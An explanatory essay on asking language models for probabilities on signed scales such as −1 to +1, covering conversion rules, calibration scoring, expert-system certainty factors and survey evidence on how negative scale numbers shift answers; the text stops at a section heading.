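# Asking language models for probabilities on a signed scale, and how scale and wording change the answer

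## What is being measured when a language model is asked for a probability

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A user can give it a statement, ask how likely the statement is to be true, and get a number back. People use these numbers to make forecasts, to decide which answers a human should check, and to find out what a model "believes". The number depends on both the statement and the elicitation format, which is how the question is asked and answered: the scale, the labels at its ends, the wording, the form of the output, and whether the model reasons before it answers.

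Suppose a user gives a model the statement "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" in three separate conversations. Asked for a percentage, the model answers 70%. Asked for a number from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), it answers 7. Asked for a number from -1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true), it answers 0.4.

These answers can all express the same probability, but a reader needs a rule, called a mapping, to convert each one. The percentage is divided by 100. The 7 becomes 0.7 if 5 means even odds and all the steps are equally wide, which is doubtful if the model treats the scale like a film rating, where 7 is a lukewarm mark. The 0.4 becomes 0.7 if zero means even odds and the scale is linear. Someone who reads the 0.4 as a probability will wrongly conclude that the model gave the statement less than even odds.

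A signed scale, such as -1 to +1, has negative and positive numbers with zero in the middle. An unsigned scale, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, has no negative numbers. No published experiment seems to compare the two directly on language models, so most claims about signed scales have to be inferred from related work.

### Credence and the three readouts

All three questions are meant to measure a credence, which is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. One traditional way to make a credence concrete is to express it as a price. Someone with a credence of 0.7 should regard 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true.

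Nobody can look up a credence in a model's weights, so researchers infer it from something they can observe. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the methods into three groups, with the film *Fight Club* as their example:

- **Stated number.** The researcher asks how confident the model is that David Fincher directed the film, and the model writes "75%".
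- **Token probability.** Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The researcher asks whether the statement is true or false and takes the probability of the token "True".
- **Frequency over repeated samples.** Generating text normally involves a random draw, so the researcher asks who directed the film 100 times. If 95 of the answers name Fincher, the estimate is 95%.

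An answer on a signed scale, once converted to a probability, belongs with the stated numbers. The three readouts may not agree. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that the spread of repeated answers comes from random sampling, and that treating this spread as uncertainty about the world requires a separate assumption.

### The probability of a statement and the confidence in an answer

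In most published experiments, researchers have the model answer a question and then ask how sure it is of its answer, rather than how likely a given statement is. A widely used prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) requests a best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". Researchers call the result "verbalized confidence"; "stated confidence" is a plainer name.

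The same knowledge can produce a low value for one of the two quantities and a high value for the other. A well-informed model should give the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a probability of perhaps 0.02, but if asked what the capital is, it should answer "Canberra" with a confidence of perhaps 0.98.

For a true-or-false question, if a statement has probability *p* and the model picks the more likely verdict, its confidence in that verdict is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Statements at 0.05 and 0.95 therefore both produce a confidence of 0.95, and only the verdict distinguishes them. On a signed scale, the sign gives the verdict, so −0.9 and +0.9 express equal confidence in opposite verdicts. However, a model that has learned to report confidence in its own verdict could write 0.9 for a statement it would label false, and the conversion to a probability would then record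 that statement as almost certainly true.

The two kinds of experiment also differ in what gets scored, which matters when applying results from one to the other. The experimenter decides how many of the fixed statements are true, whereas stated confidence is scored against whether the model answered correctly, which can change with the prompt. If a new wording changes the answers as well as the numbers, a better score may have little to do with how the model expresses confidence.

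Matta and colleagues found that a model's stated confidences can be badly inconsistent when read as probabilities of statements. They put 1,500 short factual questions to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, sampled 16 answers to each, and asked the model after each answer for the probability that it was correct. Only one of several rival answers can be right, so the probabilities for the distinct answers to a question should add up to 1. On average the sum differed from 1 by about 5, because the model gave probabilities near 1 to many answers that excluded each other.

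Some researchers ask models about the statement itself. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for the probability of an event that the researchers specified, such as that a given patient has chronic kidney disease or that a given player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf. This is much closer to the usual purpose of a signed scale.

### Scoring the numbers

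Suppose a model assigns probabilities to ten statements. It gives 80% to five of them, four of which are true, and 20% to the other five, one of which is true.

These answers are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the statements are true. Of the statements given 80%, 80% are true, and likewise for 20%. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated probability, take the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of true statements, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here both gaps are zero, so the ECE is 0.

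The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. For eight of the ten statements, the difference is 0.2, and its square is 0.04. For the other two, the difference is 0.8, and its square is 0.64. The squares add up to 1.60, so the Brier score is 0.16.

Discrimination is how well the numbers separate true statements from false ones, regardless of how high or low the numbers are overall. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen true statement got a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Five true and five false statements make 25 pairs. The true statement has the higher number in 16 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the false one is higher in 1, so the AUROC is (16 + 8/2)/25 = 0.80.

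Now keep the statements and the two groups, and change only the numbers:

| Numbers given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 50% for everything | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The AUROC is identical in the top three rows because it depends only on the order of the numbers, so any mapping that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Converting signed answers with the wrong order-preserving rule can therefore worsen the ECE and the Brier score without changing how well the model separates true from false. If two formats differ only in ECE, the conversion may be the cause.

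The bottom row has the opposite problem. A model that answers 50% every time gets a perfect ECE but provides no information, a weakness that Tian and colleagues note in their own use of the measure. Matta and colleagues make the same point about a model that always reports its overall accuracy. They add that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the model, so probabilities that are perfectly calibrated across a whole benchmark can be far off on one topic within it.

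The Brier score penalizes both failures. If the true chance of a statement is *q* and the model reports *r*, the expected score is (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest (best) only when *r* = *q*. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

Published figures can be hard to compare because papers use the same or similar names for different metrics. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, while Matta and colleagues take the square root of such an average over 20 bins. The column that Tian's group labels "AUC" measures how accurate the remaining answers are as one drops more of the least confident ones, which is different from AUROC.

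### Whether there is a credence behind the number

This arithmetic can be done whether or not a model has beliefs. Researchers still write as though models have beliefs, and Keeling and Street defend three claims about this practice.

Their semantic claim is that scientists who attribute 80% confidence to a model generally mean it literally. Researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions, not only ones about which token comes next, which counts against reading the statement as shorthand for a fact about next-token probabilities. They also argue against reading it as shorthand for "we can extract a usefully calibrated number from this system", citing researchers who say they want honest models and worry that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has confidence of its own that the number could misreport.

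The metaphysical claim is more guarded. Models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. A model's own reports are weak evidence, because training makes it reproduce the way humans talk. A better argument would be that credences best explain some ability, such as navigating a text-only environment. Keeling and Street think this argument is premature, since statistical patterns in language might also explain the ability. They give some weight to evidence from probes, small separate networks that use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. But a model could contain information about truth without having beliefs, and even if it has beliefs, they may not come in degrees.

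Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the three readouts may not track them. A stated number is one random sample, and another run might have produced a different one. Frequencies over repeated samples depend on settings the user controls, especially temperature, which makes the distribution flatter or steeper. Keeling and Street accept that some settings are non-arbitrary, but say nobody has given a reason why the frequencies should reflect credences even then. Token probabilities apply to tokens, while credences apply to propositions, and different tokens, such as "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", can affirm the same proposition. One might add up their probabilities and compare the total with the total for the various ways of saying no. But this leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes, and there is no obvious way to include them. Two questions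 with the same meaning can also produce different token probabilities.

The complaint about stated numbers is the weakest of these. It shows that a single answer is noisy, and a researcher can reduce noise by asking many times and averaging the answers, as Keeling and Street more or less concede. Averaging cannot remove a consistent shift, where a model gives higher probabilities on one scale than on another however often one asks. Their point about equivalent questions extends to this case. A credence attaches to the statement, so if a percentage and a converted signed answer reliably differ, at most one of them can equal the credence.

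Philosophers still disagree about belief talk for models, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey positions that range from treating it as a category error to taking it at face value. More recent experiments mostly avoid the dispute. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains, with 16 prompts per case that asked for probabilities or decisions. They tested whether one hidden number per case could predict the answers. For the most capable models it could, and for the best of these, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of a number inferred from the other answers. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the answers.

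This makes it hard to dismiss stated probabilities from strong models as meaningless. It does not refute Keeling and Street, who use "credence" to mean a real internal state that helps cause behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes a separate limit. Two states of a model can produce the same prediction now but respond differently to new evidence, so one measurement, on any scale, leaves part of the belief unmeasured.

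### Judging a format with the metaphysics left open

A reader who has no view on whether models have credences can still ask whether one format produces better numbers than another. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, offer a useful starting point. They propose that an internal state of a model counts as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and actually used by the model in producing its output. They had internal activity in mind and were sceptical about reading beliefs off behaviour alone, so applying their standards to written answers is an adaptation. Three tests carry over easily:

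- Accuracy: the converted numbers should earn a good Brier score and a good AUROC on statements whose truth is known.
- Coherence: the numbers should obey the rules of probability. If "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" gets 0.7, its negation should get 0.3, which on a symmetric signed scale means 0.4 and -0.4.
- Stability: a rewording that keeps the meaning should leave the number roughly where it was.

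Stability and the negation rule are each easy to satisfy on their own. A model that writes 0 on a signed scale for every statement satisfies both perfectly, though it breaks other rules of probability, because three mutually exclusive answers would get 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5. Matta and colleagues found a milder case of this easy stability in practice. Confidence scores that bunched near certainty moved by only 0.025 on average between paraphrases of a question, while estimates from repeated sampling moved by 0.163 but used the whole range and separated right from wrong answers far better.

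## Converting a signed answer into a probability

The simplest rule treats a signed scale as a probability scale with different numbers printed on it. If the scale runs from a lowest value *L* to a highest value *U*, and the model answers *s*, then

p = (s − L)/(U − L).

This linear mapping converts a signed answer s to a probability of (s + 1)/2 on a scale from −1 to +1, and (s + 100)/200 on a scale from −100 to +100. A probability p converts back to 2p − 1 on the −1 to +1 scale, so 0.9 becomes +0.8.

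The formula assumes that the ends of the scale mean certainty and that equal steps along the scale represent equal steps in probability, so zero means even odds. A prompt that labels −1 "certainly false" and +1 "certainly true" defines the ends of the scale but not the values between them, so a reader could reasonably interpret +0.6 in several ways.

### Four readings of +0.6

| What +0.6 might mean | Calculation | Probability |
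|---|---|---|
| A position on a relabelled probability scale | (0.6 + 1)/2 | 0.80 |
| "60% sure it is true" | 0.6 as it stands | 0.60 |
| Movement from a prior of 0.10 towards certainty | 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Log-odds, after rescaling to +3 on −5 to +5 | e³/(1 + e³) | 0.95 |

Under the "60% sure" reading, the sign of an answer is a verdict and its size is the confidence in that verdict. An answer of −0.6 then means "60% sure it is false", or a probability of 0.40 that the statement is true. This reading fails near zero, where +0.3 becomes 0.30 and −0.3 becomes 0.70, so the mildly positive answer gets the lower probability. The convention only works for answers at least 0.5 away from zero, because anyone who thinks a statement more likely true than false must be more than 50% sure of it. It is still easy to slip into because "60% sure" is more natural English than "+0.6 on a scale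 centred on zero". A batch of signed answers with almost nothing between −0.5 and +0.5 would be a hint that a model is using this convention, though a model that gives mostly extreme probabilities would leave the same gap.

The movement reading needs a prior, the probability before the evidence came in. An answer of +0.6 means that the evidence moved the probability 60% of the way from the prior to 1. A negative answer means that it moved the probability toward 0, so −0.6 from a prior of 0.10 gives 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.04. From a prior of 0.50, +0.6 gives 0.80, the same as the linear mapping.

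The odds of a statement are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Zero means even odds, and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1. Log-odds have no upper limit, so if a signed answer is read as log-odds, the resulting probability depends heavily on the numbers printed on the scale. The answers +0.6 on −1 to +1, +3 on −5 to +5 and +60 on −100 to +100 all give the same probability under the linear mapping. Read as log-odds, they give 0.65, 0.95 and a number almost indistinguishable from 1. The ends of the −5 to +5 scale also no longer mean certainty, because +5 converts to 0.993, which contradicts the prompt if it labels +5 "certainly true".

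### Belief scales in expert systems

Signed scales for belief are much older than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers who built expert systems, which imitated a specialist's judgement by following hand-written rules, needed a way to attach uncertainty to those rules.

MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections, used numbers from −1 to +1 called certainty factors. A rule might link the evidence that an organism is gram-positive and grows in clumps to the hypothesis that it is *Staphylococcus*, with a certainty factor for the strength of the link. As Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article, explains, a certainty factor represents a change in belief and says nothing directly about how strongly anyone believes the hypothesis afterwards. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who created the model, first defined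 it this way:

- if the evidence raises the probability, CF = (posterior − prior)/(1 − prior);
- if the evidence lowers it, CF = (posterior − prior)/prior.

The posterior is the probability after the evidence. Solving for it gives the movement reading in the table above.

Under this definition, the final probability can depend on which finding the doctor enters first. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013; first presented at a workshop in 1985) gives an example with a prior of 0.4, one piece of evidence worth +0.7 and another worth −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, it falls to 0.20 and then rises to 0.76. This happens because upward moves are measured against the distance to 1 and downward moves against the distance to 0.

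Heckerman's repair was to define the certainty factor through the likelihood ratio, written λ. This is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem says that the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by λ, and since multiplication gives the same result in any order, the problem disappears. Many functions squeeze λ into the range from −1 to +1, and Heckerman showed that infinitely many satisfy the properties that MYCIN's creators wanted. Two are useful here:

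- CF = (λ − 1)/λ when λ is at least 1, and λ − 1 when it is smaller. This version reproduces MYCIN's own rule for combining evidence. Two favourable factors of 0.5 and 0.9 combine in MYCIN to 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. In likelihood ratios they are 2 and 10, whose product is 20, and 19/20 is again 0.95.
- CF = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). This version combines evidence a little differently from MYCIN but has a simpler connection to probability.

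An answer of +0.6 is a likelihood ratio of 2.5 under the first formula and 4 under the second. Here is where it leads from two different priors:

| Definition of +0.6 | From a prior of 0.10 | From a prior of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original MYCIN definition | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| (λ − 1)/λ, so λ = 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), so λ = 4 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The bottom row is linked to the linear mapping. When the prior is 1/2, the formula (λ − 1)/(λ + 1) equals 2p − 1, where p is the posterior. Heckerman turned this into a method for questioning experts. Asking someone to imagine a hypothesis at even odds and then give its probability in light of the evidence is equivalent to asking them to start at 0 and give a certainty factor. Anyone who applies the linear mapping to a number that expresses a change in belief therefore assumes the belief started at even odds. That may be harmless for a statement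 about two rivers, but for a diagnosis that applies to one patient in ten, the mapping can give 0.80 when the correct posterior is 0.31.

MYCIN's developers also did not consistently distinguish the level of a probability from a change in it. Heckerman reports that they asked experts questions such as "How strongly does E confirm H?", but had a rough idea that the answers corresponded to the posterior probability, which is a level. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, their own account, describes how they first turned to probability theory to define the values and gradually rejected a purely probabilistic meaning.

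MYCIN nevertheless performed as well as specialists. This is weak evidence for the scale, because a later sensitivity analysis, cited by Heckerman, found that the program's performance did not depend strongly on the exact certainty factors. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, suggested that MYCIN avoided problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Shortliffe himself later described the model's limitations with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, where they recommended a representation more firmly grounded in probability theory.

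PROSPECTOR, a system from SRI International that helped geologists judge where minerals might lie, used a signed scale. Users indicated whether they had observed a piece of evidence by giving a number from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). *The muPROSPECTOR Mineral Consultant System* (McCammon, 1986) defines 0 as having no opinion either way.

PROSPECTOR kept a prior for each piece of evidence, and an answer of 0 left that prior unchanged. A positive answer moved the probability of the evidence part of the way from its prior to 1, and the program then moved the probability of its conclusion the same fraction of the way towards its value if the evidence were certain. Suppose a deposit has a prior of 0.05, and a probability of 0.30 if a certain kind of fault is definitely present. If a geologist answers +3 about the fault, on the scale from −5 to +5, the deposit's probability rises three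 fifths of the way from 0.05 to 0.30, which is 0.20. A +3 therefore meant three fifths of the distance to certainty, not log-odds of 3, although the scale would also suit log-odds.

A parallel tradition uses log-odds. Heckerman traces it to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1878 called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence", and notes that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good arrived at it independently. The weights of independent pieces of evidence can be added, which makes the measure attractive. But a weight of evidence is also a change, in this case to the log-odds, so the resulting probability depends on the prior. A weight of +3 raises a prior of 0.10 to 0.69, and gives 0.95 only if the prior was 0.50.

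### What zero can mean

The linear mapping turns 0 into 0.5. An answer of 0 could stand for that probability, but it could also reflect no opinion, evidence that has not moved the estimate from the base rate, or a way of declining to answer.

The linear mapping can worsen a score most when 0 means "no change from the base rate". Suppose ten of a hundred patients have a disease, and a model answers 0 for all of them because their records contain nothing informative. Under that meaning, the correct conversion is 0.10, which gives a Brier score of 0.09. The linear mapping converts every answer to 0.50, which raises the Brier score to 0.25. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.16 comes entirely from the conversion.

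"No opinion" has no single correct conversion, and the choice can be arbitrary. In PROSPECTOR, it left the prior unchanged. McCammon's own program, a simplified successor to PROSPECTOR for small computers, let users answer yes, no or "don't know". When a "don't know" led to no alternative line of questioning, the program recorded the answer as uncertain but treated it as a no. McCammon's reason was that most models of mineral deposits rely on positive evidence, so not knowing about a sign has the same effect as not finding it. That may be sensible in prospecting.

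A refusal is a missing answer. If a model writes 0 to avoid a question about a politician's guilt, converting it to 0.5 puts an invented probability into the data. Dropping all the zeros would also discard real judgements of even odds. A prompt can avoid much of this problem by stating that 0 means "equally likely to be true or false" and offering a separate response, such as "no answer", for everything else.

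An answer of 50% on an unsigned scale is also ambiguous, because it can reflect a considered judgement or the lack of one. A signed scale adds the everyday associations of zero, which often means nothing, none or neutral. Survey researchers have studied how people react to such numbers, but the conversion formula doesn't account for those reactions.

Even when zero is clearly defined, a single number on a signed scale can't show whether the evidence is balanced or missing. The probability that a fair coin lands heads is 0.5, because the evidence is good and evenly balanced. A claim about a language the model has never encountered might also get 0.5, because the model has no evidence either way, so both answers become 0 on the signed scale.

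The theory of imprecise probabilities handles this by replacing the single number with an interval from the lowest probability the evidence allows to the highest. The coin might get an interval from 0.49 to 0.51, and the unfamiliar claim one from 0.05 to 0.95. On a scale from −1 to +1, these become −0.02 to +0.02 and −0.90 to +0.90. The two intervals have the same midpoint and differ only in width. A few informative sentences about the language could change the probability of the claim a lot, while another description of the coin should hardly affect the probability for the coin.

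*Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Its example asks which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales are both possible answers, and they hosted it together. An equal split of probability between the two could reflect either knowledge that they co-hosted or ignorance of which one hosted. The paper's prompt therefore asks the model for the smallest plausible and largest defensible probability of each answer. The width of the interval between them measures how undetermined that answer's probability is.

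They tested whether scores for the two kinds of uncertainty respond differently to a known source of noise. A model saw examples of a hidden rule for transforming words, such as shifting every letter one place along the alphabet, and had to apply the rule to a new word. The researchers then changed letters of the output to lower case at random, at rates from 0 to 0.5. Since their scoring ignored case, this created several acceptable answers without changing the rule. Uncertainty scores from single probabilities rose with the noise, as they should. Scores for how undetermined the probabilities were stayed flat, which is also right, because the noise was irreducible and did not add to the model's uncertainty about the rule.

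This is good evidence that a second number can hold information that the first does not, at least on an artificial task. But the second number is not necessarily trustworthy, because the model also writes the interval and could be as overconfident about its limits as about its best estimate. For someone using a signed scale, adding a question about the range is more promising than trying to use 0 for both meanings.

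### What changing the scale can do by itself

Part of any difference researchers find between two scales may come from arithmetic. They can isolate that part by holding the model's judgements fixed and changing only the numbers that express them.

A linear relabelling of the scale does not change the Brier score once the answers are converted back to probabilities. The ECE also stays the same, provided that the bins cover the same probabilities. But a squared error computed directly on the signed answers is in different units. On a scale from −1 to +1, a probability p becomes the signed answer 2p − 1, and the outcome becomes 2y − 1, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The gap between them is 2(p − y), and its square is 4(p − y)², so a squared error of 0.64 in signed units is a Brier score of 0.16. On −100 to +100, the factor is 40,000 instead of 4. Squared errors from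 scales of different lengths can be compared only after each is divided by the square of its scale's length.

A curved mapping is another matter. Take ten statements to which a model answers +0.6, eight of which turn out to be true, and apply the four readings from earlier:

| Reading | Probability | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| "60% sure" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
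| Movement from 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Log-odds, from +3 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The model looks perfectly calibrated, badly underconfident or badly overconfident depending on the conversion. If about 95% of the statements had been true, the log-odds conversion would have given the best calibration. Outcomes can therefore help to choose a conversion, as they do in fitted mappings, but choosing a format's conversion after seeing the results gives that format an advantage in a comparison.

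AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, so any strictly increasing mapping leaves it unchanged. The linear and log-odds readings are both strictly increasing, but the "60% sure" reading is not, because it gives weakly positive answers lower probabilities than weakly negative ones.

The movement reading is guaranteed to keep statements in order of probability only if they all have the same prior. In Adams's counterexample for certainty factors, one hypothesis rises from 0.8 to 0.9, a certainty factor of 0.5, and another rises from 0.2 to 0.8, a factor of 0.75. The less probable hypothesis has the higher factor, so a doctor who acts on the largest factor will pursue the wrong one. Adams noted that equal priors would remove the problem. *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity of Two Rule Based Belief Languages* (1992) cites later results showing that certainty factors and a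 Bayesian method rank hypotheses alike under certain independence assumptions. Those results do not solve the problem for a general set of questions about unrelated statements with very different base rates. If a model reports changes on such a set, its AUROC can fall even though its probabilities rank the statements well.

Rounding is the next suspect, because scales differ in how many answers they offer. Suppose that a model's probabilities are calibrated before rounding, and that it then rounds each one to the nearest multiple of *d*. As the formula for the expected Brier score showed, reporting *r* when the true chance is *q* adds (r − q)² to the score. If the probabilities are spread evenly within each step, the rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −d/2 and +d/2, and the average square of such an error is

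(1/d) ∫ x² dx, from −d/2 to +d/2, which equals d²/12.

The rounding penalty is tiny for most scales. One decimal place on a scale from 0 to 1 allows 11 answers, so *d* is 0.1 and rounding adds about 0.0008. One decimal place on a scale from −1 to +1 allows 21 answers, which halves *d* and cuts the penalty to a quarter, about 0.0002. Two decimal places on the 0 to 1 scale would make the penalty smaller still. Even on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, where *d* is 0.25, rounding adds only 0.005.

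The rounding penalty depends on the numbers the model actually uses, which may be far fewer than the scale allows. A model that writes only −1, 0 and +1 has a step of 0.5 in probability and a penalty of about 0.02, however many decimals the prompt permits. Rounding can also lower AUROC, because it is not a strictly increasing mapping and can turn different answers into ties. The d²/12 result is an average that depends on calibration, and for an overconfident model, rounding towards 0.5 can even improve the score. Still, if two formats with reasonably fine answers differ by 0.02 in Brier score, rounding is very unlikely to be the reason.

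Answers at the ends of the scale matter far more under a logarithmic score, which some researchers prefer because it penalizes confident errors heavily. The score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and lower is better. If a model answers +1, the linear mapping gives a probability of 1 that the statement is true and 0 that it is false. If the statement is false, the score is −ln 0, which is infinite, and one such answer among ten thousand makes the average infinite too. The Brier score for the same mistake is 1, the worst possible for one statement, but it adds only 0.0001 to an average over ten thousand.

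Rounding makes an infinite log loss more likely, since a model that would have said 0.97 may have to answer +1 on a coarse scale. Researchers often respond by moving the end probabilities inwards, for example from 1 to 0.99. A false statement rated at the top of the scale then has a log loss of 4.6, compared with 6.9 if the limit is 0.999. The choice of limit is arbitrary and can decide which format scores better if one of them attracts more extreme answers, so it needs to be the same for both formats and fixed in advance.

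All these results concern a single set of judgements written on different scales. They do not show that a model that answers 80% on a probability scale will answer +0.6 when asked on a signed scale. It might answer +0.8, which converts to 90%, and no property of the Brier score or AUROC rules that out.

### The symmetry test

A researcher can check whether a model's answers are consistent, without knowing which statements are true, by asking about a statement and, in a separate conversation, about its negation. The two answers should sum to 1 on a probability scale, or to 0 on a signed scale centred on zero.

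Under the linear mapping, the signed answers to a statement and its negation sum to 0 exactly when their probabilities sum to 1. If the signed answers are *a* and *b*, the probabilities sum to 1 + (a + b)/2. For example, if a model gives +0.6 to a statement and −0.4 to its negation, the signed answers sum to +0.2, and the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.30, which sum to 1.10. The gap is twice as large on the signed scale, so researchers should convert both formats to probabilities before comparing them.

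The negation has to be exact. "The Rhine is longer than the Danube" is not the negation of "The Danube is longer than the Rhine", because the rivers could be equally long. This hardly matters for rivers, but it matters a great deal for "The minister will resign this week" and "The minister will resign next week", which can both be false.

The test detects a constant bias towards positive answers. If a model adds the same amount to every answer, that amount is half the sum of the two signed answers, and taking half their difference removes it. In the example, (0.6 − (−0.4))/2 gives +0.5, or a probability of 0.75. The test also detects a model that reports its confidence in its verdict without the sign, because answers of +0.9 to both a statement and its negation sum to 1.8 instead of 0.

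But passing the test doesn't show which mapping is correct. An answer of +0.6 to a statement and −0.6 to its negation passes under all four readings. The linear probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, the "60% sure" probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and the log-odds probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The movement reading also passes if the negation gets its own prior of 0.90, because the statement then rises from 0.10 to 0.64 and the negation falls from 0.90 to 0.36. A model that halves every answer would pass too, since +0.3 and −0.3 also sum to zero. Experiments are needed to find out how often models pass.

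A statement with a known chance can help show which mapping a model uses. For example, a tester could tell the model that an urn holds 80 red balls and 20 blue ones, then ask about the statement "The next ball drawn at random will be red" on a scale from −5 to +5. A model using the linear mapping should answer +3. One that expresses "80% sure" as 80% of the maximum score should answer +4, and one that uses natural log-odds should answer about +1.4. The evidence is only suggestive, because a model might do arithmetic for an urn but use the scale more loosely for a claim about history or medicine.

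## What surveys of people show about negative numbers on a scale

The numbers printed on a scale also affect people's answers, and survey researchers have measured how much. The classic demonstration is *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991), which reports three experiments.

In July 1988, interviewers from the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life. Each person saw a card showing an 11-step ladder, with "not at all successful" at the bottom and "extremely successful" at the top. The steps were numbered from 0 to 10 for about half the sample, chosen at random, and from −5 to +5 for everyone else.

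On the unsigned ladder, 34% of people chose one of the six lowest steps (0 to 5), compared with 13% on the signed ladder (−5 to 0). About half of this gap came from the middle step, which 20% of people chose when it was labeled 5 and 9% chose when it was labeled 0. The share who chose a step below the middle fell from 14% to 4%. With both ladders coded from 0 to 10, the mean was 6.4 on the unsigned ladder and 7.3 on the signed one.

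If these answers had been about probability, the linear mapping would have turned them into averages of 0.64 and 0.73, which are 0.09 apart. A constant shift of 0.09 in calibrated probabilities adds 0.09², or about 0.008, to the Brier score. That is small, but ten times as much as rounding to an 11-step scale adds.

### Embarrassment or a change of meaning

One explanation is that people dislike giving themselves a negative mark. Another is that the numbers change what the bottom label means. "Not at all successful" could describe a life without notable successes or a life of failure. A scale that starts at 0 suggests the first meaning, while one that starts at −5, with zero in the middle, suggests the second. Someone who has done all right, with no triumphs or disasters, therefore belongs near the bottom of the first scale and near the middle of the second.

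The Allensbach survey fits both explanations. In their second experiment, Schwarz and colleagues gave 101 German students an anonymous questionnaire. Half rated their own success and childhood happiness, and the other half rated their parents'. The table shows the means with both scales coded from 0 to 10.

| Question | 0 to 10 | −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Own success | 5.96 | 7.38 |
| Parents' success | 7.04 | 8.13 |
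| Own childhood happiness | 6.17 | 8.08 |
| Parents' childhood happiness | 5.38 | 7.04 |

Embarrassment should matter less in an anonymous questionnaire, and even less when people rate someone else. But the shift was large, and not significantly smaller when students rated their parents than when they rated themselves. This is evidence against embarrassment as the explanation, but it isn't decisive. Students may feel protective of their parents, and with about 13 people in each of its eight conditions, the experiment could only have detected a big difference between the two shifts.

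The experiment also varied the bottom label, using "unsuccessful" for some students and "not so successful" for others. Schwarz and colleagues had expected the second label to be more ambiguous, so a change of meaning should have produced a larger shift with that label. When it didn't, they concluded that "unsuccessful" must be just as ambiguous, which is plausible but contradicts what they had assumed when they chose the labels.

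In the third experiment, 22 students drew conclusions from other people's answers. A business student called Peter K. had supposedly rated his exam success at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, or at the equivalent −3 on a scale from −5 to +5. Readers who saw the 2 guessed, on average, that he had failed 0.91 exams, and those who saw the −3 guessed 1.73. Similarly, readers guessed, on average, that a man had seen a doctor 1.0 times in the past month if he rated his satisfaction with his health at 1, and 2.2 times if he rated it at −4.

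Embarrassment can't explain this result, because nobody was rating themselves. It is the best evidence that negative numbers change what people take a label to mean, but the sample was tiny, and a minus sign might make any answer look worse without changing how people understand the label. The result also suggests that reading signed answers by eye, without converting them, can mislead.

Other studies also suggest that embarrassment is not the explanation. In *The numeric values of rating scales*, Schwarz and Hippler (1994) found that people rated politicians more favourably on a scale from −5 to +5 than on one from 0 to 10. The effect appeared in both mail surveys and telephone interviews, so it does not depend on seeing the scale.

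The numbers on a scale can change people's answers even when none are negative. *Formal features of rating scales and the interpretation of question meaning* also examines how numeric values affect people's reading of vague quantifiers. Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, cite a Pew Research Center experiment that renumbered a political left–right scale from 0–6 to 1–7. Fewer people then chose the midpoint, and answers moved towards the lower end.

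### Smaller shifts, no shift and a reversal

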